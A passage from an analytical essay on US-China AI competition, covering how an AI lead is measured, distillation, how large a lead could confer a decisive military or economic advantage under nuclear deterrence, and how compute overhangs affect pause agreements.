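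Russia's military buildup before the First World War was also gradual, and no new regiment or railway line gave German leaders an obvious day to act. But the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo, which was unrelated to the buildup, gave them an occasion. Similarly, a crisis over something other than AI could give a government the chance to act on a fear it had held for years. Delaney observes that if fighting over Taiwan had already begun, Chinese attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish.

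A slow takeoff allows more time for such occasions to arise. Suppose that an alarming event happens twice a year and that each one has a 2 percent chance of leading a government to take serious preventive action. An 18-month takeoff would include three events and a 6 percent chance of action, while a ten-year takeoff would include 20 events and a 33 percent chance. For the ten-year takeoff to have the same 6 percent chance, the chance per event would have to fall to about 0.3 percent. Governments might well become that much calmer as they got used to AI, but gradual progress does not guarantee it.

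A government could also learn little from the date of an event about how close the danger was. On Gan's 18-month path, an event on a random day would have about a five-in-six chance of coming before the rival was halfway through the takeoff. RAND researchers have found that early intervention works best, but a government that acted early would be acting on the weakest evidence.

Making preventive attacks less useful could reduce the danger without agreement on a threshold. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's proposals include dispersing and hardening AI facilities. But if a rival hardened its AI projects while refusing negotiation and transparency, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat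 that as confirmation of hostile intent. Large fortified data centers take years to build and are hard to hide from satellites, so their construction could provide the visible trigger that gradual progress in AI does not.

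## How a lead is measured and how it changes when progress accelerates

People who say that China is six months behind the United States in AI may mean that the best Chinese model today matches the best American model of six months ago, or that Chinese developers need six more months to match today's best American model. The independent analyst scaling01 (2026) calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The two gaps can differ by a factor of two or more, and both can shrink while the leader's systems pull further ahead in capability.

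### Four measures of a lead

A lead usually means the backward-looking gap, or calendar lag. This gap depends only on past events, so anyone with good records of both countries' models can calculate it. Catch-up time is forward-looking because it depends on how fast the follower will move if the leader stops. The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are at a given moment, on some index or test. A lead can also consist of private ideas, meaning methods the leader has discovered and the follower hasn't.

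A government worried about its defenses needs to know the capability gap, since the danger comes from what a rival's AI can do now, while a leader deciding whether it can safely pause needs to know the catch-up time.

These measures can move in opposite directions. Gan's equations give this path for a follower that starts six months behind, if both countries develop AI at full speed through an 18-month takeoff:

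| Months since the start | Calendar lag | Capability gap, as a share of the takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 months | 6% |
| 6 | 5.9 months | 10% |
| 12 | 5.7 months | 19% |
| 18 | 4.9 months | 64% |

By the end, the follower's calendar lag has shrunk by about a month, but its capability gap is 11 times as large as at the start. Its catch-up time has also fallen, from 12 months to about 10. An official who tracked only the calendar lag would conclude that the follower was slowly catching up.

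### Kokotajlo's correction

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project once confused two of these measures. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he considered a takeoff that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times as fast. He used a toy model to argue that a single project could still pull far ahead in such a world. Many people thought this was impossible because the project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined.

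In the model, several projects discover ideas, and each project can publish an idea or hoard it. A project can use its own hoarded ideas and all the public ones. In a later version of the model, a project that can use more ideas also discovers new ones faster, so the project with the largest hoard is slightly faster than its closest rival, and its hoard grows by more each year. It can pull away from every rival even though the rest of the world together discovers far more than it does.

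Leaks and spying would slow this down, but Kokotajlo expected that they would speed up much less than research would. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. He concluded that a project could plausibly keep a lead of several months to three years, which he thought might be decisive at that pace.

A few months later he found a mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage). He had treated a lead in hoarded ideas as if it were a lead in time. If one project is 90 ideas ahead and its rival discovers 30 ideas a year, the rival needs three years to reach the leader's current position. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the rival discovers 300 ideas a year and needs less than four months.

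Whether the lead in time shrinks depends on where the leader's progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares projects that share nothing with each other to two identical cars accelerating up a highway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car reaches every point three seconds after the first. If both accelerate at 3 meters per second squared, the first car is about 14 meters ahead when the second one starts, and more than 100 meters ahead ten seconds later.

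Suppose the leader discovers only 10 percent of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90 percent from public research. Kokotajlo compares public research to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and supplies 90 percent of the first car's acceleration. At 10 meters per second, a gap of 30 meters puts the first car three seconds ahead. Once the wind has brought both cars to 30 meters per second, the same gap puts it only one second ahead. The first car's own engine adds a little distance, but not nearly enough to keep it three seconds ahead.

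Kokotajlo decided his original argument was wrong. He wrote that if the leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the 20th century. He still thought a single company doing about 30 percent of the important research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably have enough.

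A commenter asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the number of ideas rather than on time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and called his model "a bit janky". If the commenter is right, the correction matters less for a rival's security than it seems, because the leader's hoard of ideas would still be growing while its lead in time shrank. Gan's follower faces a leader in this situation.

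The 90 percent figure is an illustration, and automated research could make the true share much lower. If a company's own AI systems do most of its research and it publishes little, most of its acceleration comes from inside the company. Its lead in time would then shrink less than in Kokotajlo's example, and the gap in capability would widen faster.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead longer than its lead suggests

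Gan's formula for the catch-up time shows why a follower six months behind can need 12 months to reach a leader that has stopped. Let *G* be the capability gap and *G*₀ its size when the leader halts. Each month the follower advances by *a* through its own research, and diffusion closes a share δ of whatever gap remains. With the leader standing still, the gap shrinks at the rate

*a* + δ*G*

Solving this equation gives the gap *t* months after the halt:

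*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ)e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ

The follower catches up when the gap reaches zero, which happens when e^(δ*t*) equals 1 + δ*G*₀/*a*. Let *u* stand for δ*G*₀/*a*, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

*T** = ln(1 + *u*)/δ

To compare this with the calendar lag, suppose that the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt. It was then covering *a* + δ*G*₀ a month, so it was *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

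(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*

If the follower copies nothing, *u* is zero and the ratio is 1, so a six-month lag takes six months to close. If diffusion starts out at about 3.9 times the follower's own research, the ratio is 2 and the same lag takes 12 months. Setting the initial gap at 100 units shows what happens along the way:

| Months after the halt | Gap remaining | Closed per month by diffusion | Closed per month by own research |
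|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

At first the follower covers almost 17 units a month, and at that pace it would close the gap in six months. After nine months, the follower has little left to copy, its own research contributes twice as much as diffusion, and its total pace has fallen by more than two-thirds.

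Gan's full model also lets the follower's own research accelerate, which changes the rates slightly but keeps the catch-up time at 12 months. Nobody has measured how much of a follower's progress comes from diffusion. The model's estimate is sensitive to the lag and the catch-up time, which are both scenario inputs. In the simple formula with a 12-month catch-up time, diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's initial progress if the lag is four months and 58 percent if it is eight.

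A follower that relies on its own research is much harder to hold off. Gan considers one that is also six months behind but has as much compute, or computing power, as the leader and copies nothing. It would catch up in 4.4 months. It can cover the leader's last six months of progress in less time because computing power has grown since the leader did the same work. Two followers with the same calendar lag can therefore differ almost threefold in catch-up time. (Continued growth in computing power would also shorten the catch-up time during an agreed pause.)

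### The gap between the United States and China

Estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 range from almost nothing to most of a year. Epoch AI tracks the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, adjusted for each test's difficulty. CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on nine tests, including two that developers could not have trained on.

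On July 16, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web pages. scaling01 compared K3 with American models on two indexes and projected when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, a more powerful Anthropic model from April. By late November, opinion had shifted again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) attributed China's difficulties to export controls, the state of its own chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's output.

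| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Time for Chinese models to match Mythos Preview | About 9 to 11 months |
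| Ahmed | Chinese models, November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Work by AI agents and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is good at both. Early results in advanced mathematics put it behind a seven-month-old American model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British and American testing institutes also found it far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. The size of that gap is uncertain because CAISI based its estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on one set of 41 tasks. Still, a rival's military planners would care more about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks than its ability to build web pages.

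The table also mixes backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. scaling01's forward-looking figures are about twice the backward-looking ones on the same index. Gan's scenario has the same ratio, but the match doesn't confirm Gan's model, because scaling01 extrapolated past trends without assuming that the leader stops, and measured the forward gap against a stronger AI model.

Other estimates give the lead as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index found that the top American model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026 and that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

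A small gap in scores can hide a large difference in ability, because scores bunch together near the top of a test. Suppose one model's odds of solving any given task are ten times another's. On a test where the weaker model solves half the tasks, the stronger one solves 91 percent. On an easier test where the weaker model solves 91 percent, the stronger one solves 99 percent. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 41 points on the first test and 8 on the second.

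Converting scores into months raises the problem Kokotajlo identified, that the same gap in capability equals fewer months when progress is faster. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best models with downloadable weights, most of them Chinese by other accounts, trailed the best closed models by four months, or 8 points on its index. That implies progress of about 2 points a month. If progress doubled in speed, the same 8 points would equal two months, and a newspaper could report that the followers had halved the gap even though they were as far behind in capability as before.

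Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their best models in mid-2026 because of legal uncertainty over dangerous capabilities, and that Kimi K3 had caught up with a generation they had already surpassed. American companies also spend longer on safety testing, which could hide another month of their lead.

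### Compute and spending

The United States has a much larger advantage in chips than in released models. In an analysis written before these 2026 models, the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. Chinese companies were spending roughly a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Brookings says that Chinese startups have limited capital and limited access to chips. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years.

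The AI Futures Project nevertheless expected China to trail by only three to six months, because the computing power of a single project matters most. The United States divides its chips among many companies. Google, probably the largest holder, had about 15 percent of the world total, and OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent. If China put most of its chips into one national project, that project could have about 10 percent. A government could pool existing chips faster than it could build new chip factories, so China might catch up more quickly than the calendar lag suggests.

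The estimate also raises doubt about Gan's figure of 12 months. To get a catch-up time that long, Gan has to assume that the follower's own research achieves only what it could with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. China's share of chips is about a fifth of America's. By Gan's formula, a follower six months behind with a fifth of the leader's computing power would catch up in just under nine months without copying anything, and sooner if it copied.

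Computing power also matters after a model is finished, because a country with more chips can run more copies of an equally good model, and run them faster. scaling01 argues that comparisons of single models therefore understate the American advantage in a real conflict.

Many who publish estimates of the lead have an interest in the result. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, says they are "not far behind" and have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and copying American models. Chinese state media have reason to emphasize a shrinking gap.

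### Distillation

In distillation, developers train a weaker "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's answers or task demonstrations. This can spread capability from one country to another without anyone stealing a file or publishing a method. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), an investigation republished by AsiaOne. In one 2024 example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model.

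Distillation appeals to developers short of chips because an answer that took a lot of computing power to produce can be reused many times as training material. But the student still needs computing power, and distillation cannot reproduce everything the teacher can do. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. This matches Gan's formula, in which a follower that mostly copies slows down as it approaches the leader.

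On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" since at least late 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies said the companies had routed requests through multiple channels to get around restrictions and had shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They also said the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy (SecureWorld, 2026, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*).

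China rejected the accusations the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, for the state-run Global Times, that the ministry promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. According to an American official, Chinese regulators had said in private talks in July that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but had made no firm commitments.

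Distillation is legal and common, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. Sources disagree about how much it has narrowed the lead. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. scaling01 found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. This could reflect distillation, or it could be that followers improve faster because the leaders have already shown what works.

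If the American official is right, China resembles Gan's baseline follower, and blocking distillation would extend the lead considerably. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it only to 13.5. If the people close to Chinese developers are right, China is more like the follower that does its own research, and a ban on distillation would extend the lead by less than American officials expect.

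The surest way to prevent others from distilling a model is not to release it. A company that withheld its best models would lose revenue, which could eventually slow its research. Foreign governments would also have less evidence of what those models could do, so the company's actual lead could grow while the lead outsiders measured stayed the same.

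## How many months of lead would confer a strategic advantage

The value of a six-month American lead over China would depend on how fast AI research was moving and how much of that research the United States could turn into military power before China caught up. Even if outsiders could measure the lead exactly, its length alone would not show whether the United States could dominate China. A navy six months ahead of its rivals in 1900 had almost no advantage, but if AI compressed decades of research into six months, the same lead might give as large an advantage as tanks have over cavalry.

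### Thirty years at industrial speed

In 2019 Kokotajlo proposed a rule for estimating how large a lead is needed at different speeds of progress. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, a single country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier, so a country 30 years ahead of everyone else would have had a decisive strategic advantage. He reasoned that if progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast as it was during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be enough. The rule assumes that the lead needed shrinks in exact proportion to the increase in speed.

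| Speed of progress, compared with the industrial age | Lead equal to 30 industrial years | Value of a six-month lead, in industrial years |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 30 years | 0.5 |
| 10 times | 3 years | 5 |
| 30 times | 1 year | 15 |
| 60 times | 6 months | 30 |
| 100 times | 3.6 months | 50 |

By this rule, a six-month lead is decisive if progress is at least 60 times as fast as in the industrial age, which makes the lead equivalent to at least 30 industrial-age years. Kokotajlo equated six months with 15 to 150 industrial-age years. The upper figure requires progress 300 times as fast, but he assumed at most 100 times.

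His evidence for the 30-year figure comes from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He wrote that in a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, only a shortage of ammunition would limit the newer ones. He also used the Elo rating system from chess, in which a player with a 400-point advantage wins about 90 percent of the time. He estimated that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910.

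That imaginary Germany arrives in 1910 with its tanks, aircraft and trained crews, whereas a country that did 30 years' worth of research in six months would have designs for new weapons but would not yet have built them. Most of Kokotajlo's examples also predate nuclear weapons. A state whose newest nuclear missiles dated from the 1990s could still destroy an attacker's cities today, so a 30-year lead is probably not decisive against a nuclear power.

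The idea that the required lead shrinks in proportion rests on two rough observations. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a 30-year lead was not enough during much of human history but was enough once industrialization began. Many other relationships would fit those two points equally well. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew his argument about how a project could keep its lead but stood by this rule. He hoped someone might find data showing that the required lead had fallen in step with the rising number of new ideas per year. A commenter added that turning ideas into capability takes unusually few resources in software, but that a software advantage must eventually produce something beyond software to be a strategic threat.

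Kokotajlo had adopted Paul Christiano's forecast of progress at 10 to 100 times the industrial pace. Christiano doubted that a company could get far enough ahead to gain a strategic advantage. He agreed that a major power might, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated.

### The Gulf War comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and at least roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops, tanks and artillery. Its forces also had time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

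Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's lead in the Gulf War. At exactly ten times the normal pace, a one-year lead would be worth ten years, half the low end of his estimate of the coalition's lead. A three-year lead would be worth thirty, which matches his estimate. He also thought a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI improved itself rapidly, because the leader might shut down a rival's forces by hacking before building much new equipment.

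Scholars disagree about how much technology decided the Gulf War. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) rejects the standard explanations, including the coalition's advanced weapons, and argues that technology produced such a lopsided result only in combination with a large difference in skill between the two armies. His critic Daryl Press held that either would have been enough. If Biddle is right, whoever leads in AI would need forces that had learned to use its new weapons well, and faster research would not make people learn faster.

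The coalition also fought with weapons that its members had spent years designing, building and practicing with. It then took more than five months to assemble its forces in the Gulf. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### What faster research does not speed up

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied how electricity changed warfare. They argue that general-purpose technologies have broad but delayed effects on military power, partly because the benefits come indirectly, through a more productive economy. They think AI will plausibly transform military affairs in this way too.

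Today's delays are long compared with a six-month lead. GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, found in July 2026 that major American weapons programs take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Even the Defense Department's rapid pathway has a five-year target. A new semiconductor factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years and a data center 1.25 to 5.5 years, according to figures collected for a RAND model of AI competition (Sytsma 2026, *Decisive Economic Advantage*).

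Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, write that defense planning depends on the pace of building weapons and the pace of scientific progress, and that AI will throw the two out of sync. They calculate that at the rate of progress before 2016, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to predict protein structures as accurately as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold already does. Meanwhile, the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031.

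A delay that affects both countries equally does not shorten the lead. If a weapon takes three years to build, a leader that starts six months earlier also finishes six months earlier. But the follower has three years to notice the weapon and find a countermeasure, which may be quicker to build.

How much the leader gains from finishing first depends on how fast production grows. The following calculation is a simple illustration that counts only quantity. If deployed forces double every *D* months in both countries, a lead of *L* months makes the leader's forces 2^(*L*/*D*) times as large as the follower's. For a six-month lead, this gives:

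| Time for deployed forces to double | Leader's numerical advantage |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 year | 1.4 to 1 |
| 6 months | 2 to 1 |
| 3 months | 4 to 1 |
| 1 month | 64 to 1 |

For a six-month lead to give an attacker the 3-to-1 advantage it needs in one of Van Evera's examples, its forces would have to double about every 3.8 months. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that automated factories could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. At 50 percent annual growth, a six-month lead would give the leader only about 22 percent more output. His claim that a few months could be decisive therefore depends much more on better weapons and hacking than on larger forces.

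### Nuclear forces

Even a large advantage in conventional weapons may not let one state dominate another that can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike of its own, which strategists call a second-strike capability. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that it would be hard for a state to overcome this limit with AI.

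In the highlights that interviewer Luisa Rodriguez published, Lalwani described three ways to take that capability away. An attacker could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles launched in reply.

Destroying every nuclear weapon would require finding every submarine that carries them in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous. Disabling the command networks would mean reaching some bunkers that lie 700 meters underground. Even then, British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the government has been destroyed. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defense system that might stop North Korea's long-range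 missiles but not Russia's.

An attack would have to be nearly perfect to destroy all of a rival's weapons. Suppose the rival has 300 weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 300 is only about 5 percent. For a 90 percent chance of leaving none, the attacker would need a 99.965 percent chance against each weapon. In practice the failures would not be independent, because one unnoticed countermeasure could save many weapons together. The attacker could not rehearse the real attack to find out whether such a countermeasure existed.

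Strategists disagree about whether it would be useful to be able to stop most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear weapons. Most academics hold that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the damage would be unacceptable. American policy has long been based on the opposite view, that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that believed this might take a larger risk, or make threats that its rival found more credible.

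*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could let the leader defeat a second strike by the mid-2030s. In this argument, nuclear deterrence survives because defeating a missile costs more than building one. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defense loses the spending race. If AI cut the price of the leader's interceptors to $100,000 while the follower's missiles still cost $1 million, the leader would win that race.

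A fall of that size would require AI to do more than replace engineers and office staff. At two launch companies that Pimpale examines, research and development is 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales are another 21 to 22 percent. If AI eliminated both, total spending would fall by a factor of only two or three. To cut it tenfold, production costs would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale argues that they could fall far, because much of the price of a satellite component reflects design and testing rather than materials.

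The argument also assumes that the follower's costs stay high. If the leader is six months ahead, the follower could start making its own missiles more cheaply about six months after the leader does. The leader would need years to put up the radar satellites and tens of thousands of orbiting interceptors that Pimpale describes, so its lead would have to last for most of that time, or grow.

### How a fast takeoff could still open a window

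For Winter-Levy, the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, those states face a window of vulnerability. The Soviet Union faced something similar on a smaller scale during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s it was slow to make its submarines quieter, and the US Navy became better at tracking them than people commonly realize, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

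A fast takeoff would be most dangerous where the leader needed little new equipment. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. If AI suddenly made sense of them, a rival might not know that its mobile missile launchers had become easier to find. The rival could see new satellites and interceptors, which would give it time to respond.

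A state can respond quickly and without advanced technology by hiding its launchers under netting, building decoys or moving the launchers faster. But Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, and they aren't sure that any credible modification would protect existing systems against weaknesses found by AI. They recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, though they warn that this could set off an arms race.

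The attacker would also be slow, because its armed forces would have to test the new methods and revise their plans, and its leader would have to risk the country's cities on an untried system. Winter-Levy expects these political and institutional delays to outlast many of the technical ones, but says nobody can know by how much.

### RAND's model of economic advantage

A country might also become dominant through its economy if a small early lead kept widening. Sytsma calls this a decisive economic advantage, which exists when a lead compounds so strongly that the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter.

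Sytsma's model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and computing hardware. Each gap tends to shrink as the follower copies and invests. But better AI encourages wider use, which improves the AI through experience, and the leader can also spend its extra income on hardware.

In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and better AI does not directly speed up AI research. Let *a* and *b* be the yearly rates at which the gaps in quality and use would shrink on their own. Let ρ measure how strongly a gap in quality widens the gap in use, and β the effect in the other direction. Both gaps keep growing if

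βρ > *ab*

With *a* and *b* both at 0.2, if β and ρ are both 0.3, the feedback is strong enough that the gaps eventually grow by about 10 percent a year. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the gaps shrink by about 10 percent a year. The size of the initial lead is not part of the condition, so it doesn't affect whether the gap grows, only how soon a growing gap becomes extreme.

Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and simulated 20 years of competition. The leader began with a first-mover period of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity. The published counts imply 500 simulations for each of the eight combinations, or 4,000 in total. Sytsma's benchmark for an extreme outcome was an income gap of 100 to 1 by year 20, which would require the leader's economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster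 than the follower's.

| First-mover period | Runs reaching 100 to 1, fast capital | Runs reaching 100 to 1, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

About half the runs overall reached the benchmark. Making the first-mover period eight times as long raised the average share from 42 to 60 percent. Doubling it from 6 to 12 months added only about 2 points, which could be chance with this many runs. The share of runs in which the gap eventually closed stayed between 20 and 24 percent.

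In this model, a first-mover period is a period in which the leader has an outside advantage of random strength, which then fades. This differs from a lead in calendar time. At medium strength, six months of this advantage would make the leader's AI about 28 percent better before any feedback.

Self-reinforcing research mattered far more than the length of the period. It was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached the benchmark. Given the range Sytsma sampled, about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have included it. By that estimate, 78 percent of the runs with self-reinforcing research reached the benchmark, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. The overall figure of one-half therefore mostly reflects how often Sytsma assumed research would reinforce itself, and is not a forecast.

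Sytsma also tested intervention by the follower once the leader's income is five times its own. The broadest package, which Sytsma calls full-stack denial, represents measures such as tight controls on advanced chips and limits on the leader's supply chains. With self-reinforcing research, even the strongest version of this package prevented a 100-to-1 gap in only 11.5 percent of cases and otherwise delayed it by 1.3 years on average. When the strongest version began much earlier, it succeeded about a quarter of the time. Without self-reinforcing research, it succeeded in 93 percent of cases even when it began at the five-to-one point, and the weakest version succeeded in 30 percent, but these results come from only about 80 runs.

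Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this most strongly in the runs where research reinforces itself. In the other runs, the strength of the intervention made a very large difference, and a moderate delay made the strongest intervention only slightly less effective.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that AI can replace human workers at every task and that both blocs can deploy it reliably without losing control of it. The model also has only one kind of good, no alliances, and feedback rates that don't change. Sytsma notes that if the follower's efforts to catch up grew with the gap, the gap could settle at a very large size instead of growing forever.

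A large economic advantage also doesn't guarantee obedience, as Sytsma acknowledges. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power, ten times Sytsma's benchmark, but still have little ability to make it give way on issues it cares about.

### Six months at slow, medium and fast takeoff

In a ten-year takeoff, a six-month lead would almost certainly not be decisive by itself. It would cover only a twentieth of the takeoff, and if progress ran at ten times the industrial pace, it would equal five years of progress at the industrial pace. The follower would have time to copy the leader's methods and protect its nuclear forces. The lead could still become dangerous if it kept growing, but in Sytsma's model even self-reinforcing research took about ten years on average to produce a 100-to-1 gap in income.

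On Gan's 18-month path, a medium case, a follower that starts six months behind finishes with a capability gap equal to 64 percent of the takeoff, and would need about ten months to close it if the leader then stopped. The leader could not build a data center in ten months at today's pace, let alone a missile defense. But it could use better software for cyberattacks, intelligence and planning with its existing weapons. That might be decisive against a state without nuclear weapons. It would probably not be enough to dominate a nuclear power, though it could give that power good reason to fear the next few years.

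With a six-month lead and a takeoff of six months or less, the leader would finish before the follower began. That lead could then amount to decades of research. The follower might have to defend its command networks against superhuman hacking without comparable AI of its own. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten those networks, but says the outcome is hugely uncertain, so nobody can rule out a decisive advantage. The leader, however, could not be sure of having one, and it would have only months before the follower completed its own takeoff. To overwhelm the follower with new weapons in that time, the leader would need factories that doubled their output every few months, so industry would have to take off as fast as research.

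## Overhangs: how a window can open or close suddenly

A country may hold chips or ideas for years before suddenly using them to build better AI. This unused potential is called an overhang. In a compute overhang, the chips are already in place, and better methods or looser rules would let developers use them immediately. In an algorithmic overhang, developers already know better methods but haven't scaled them up, either because they lack the chips or a rule forbids it.

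Capability can then jump even if the supply of chips and ideas has grown smoothly. Suppose a laboratory stops improving its AI at the start of Gan's 18-month takeoff, while its computing power keeps doubling every six months. When it resumes at full speed, Gan's equations give these times:

| Length of the pause | Computing power at the restart | Time the takeoff then takes | Time for its second half |
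|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times | 18 months | 2.9 months |
| 1 year | 4 times | 11.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 2 years | 16 times | 6.5 months | 1.4 months |
| 3 years | 64 times | 3.6 months | 0.8 months |

After a three-year pause, a rival that waited for the halfway mark would have about 24 days to respond instead of almost three months.

An algorithmic overhang builds up in much the same way. If researchers find one useful method a month but a rule bars developers from using any of them, a developer that broke the rule after two years could put 24 methods into its next model. Getting the methods to work together and training the model might still take months, but the developer wouldn't have to repeat the research.

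### The agreement clock

A compute overhang can also undermine an agreement to pause. In Gan's main example, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI for 36 months, and inspectors check that they comply. The gap in capability stays fixed, but both countries keep adding chips, so a secret program that starts later has more computing power and takes less time to reach the leader's frozen level. If the follower started one at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. It would need 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 if it started after two.

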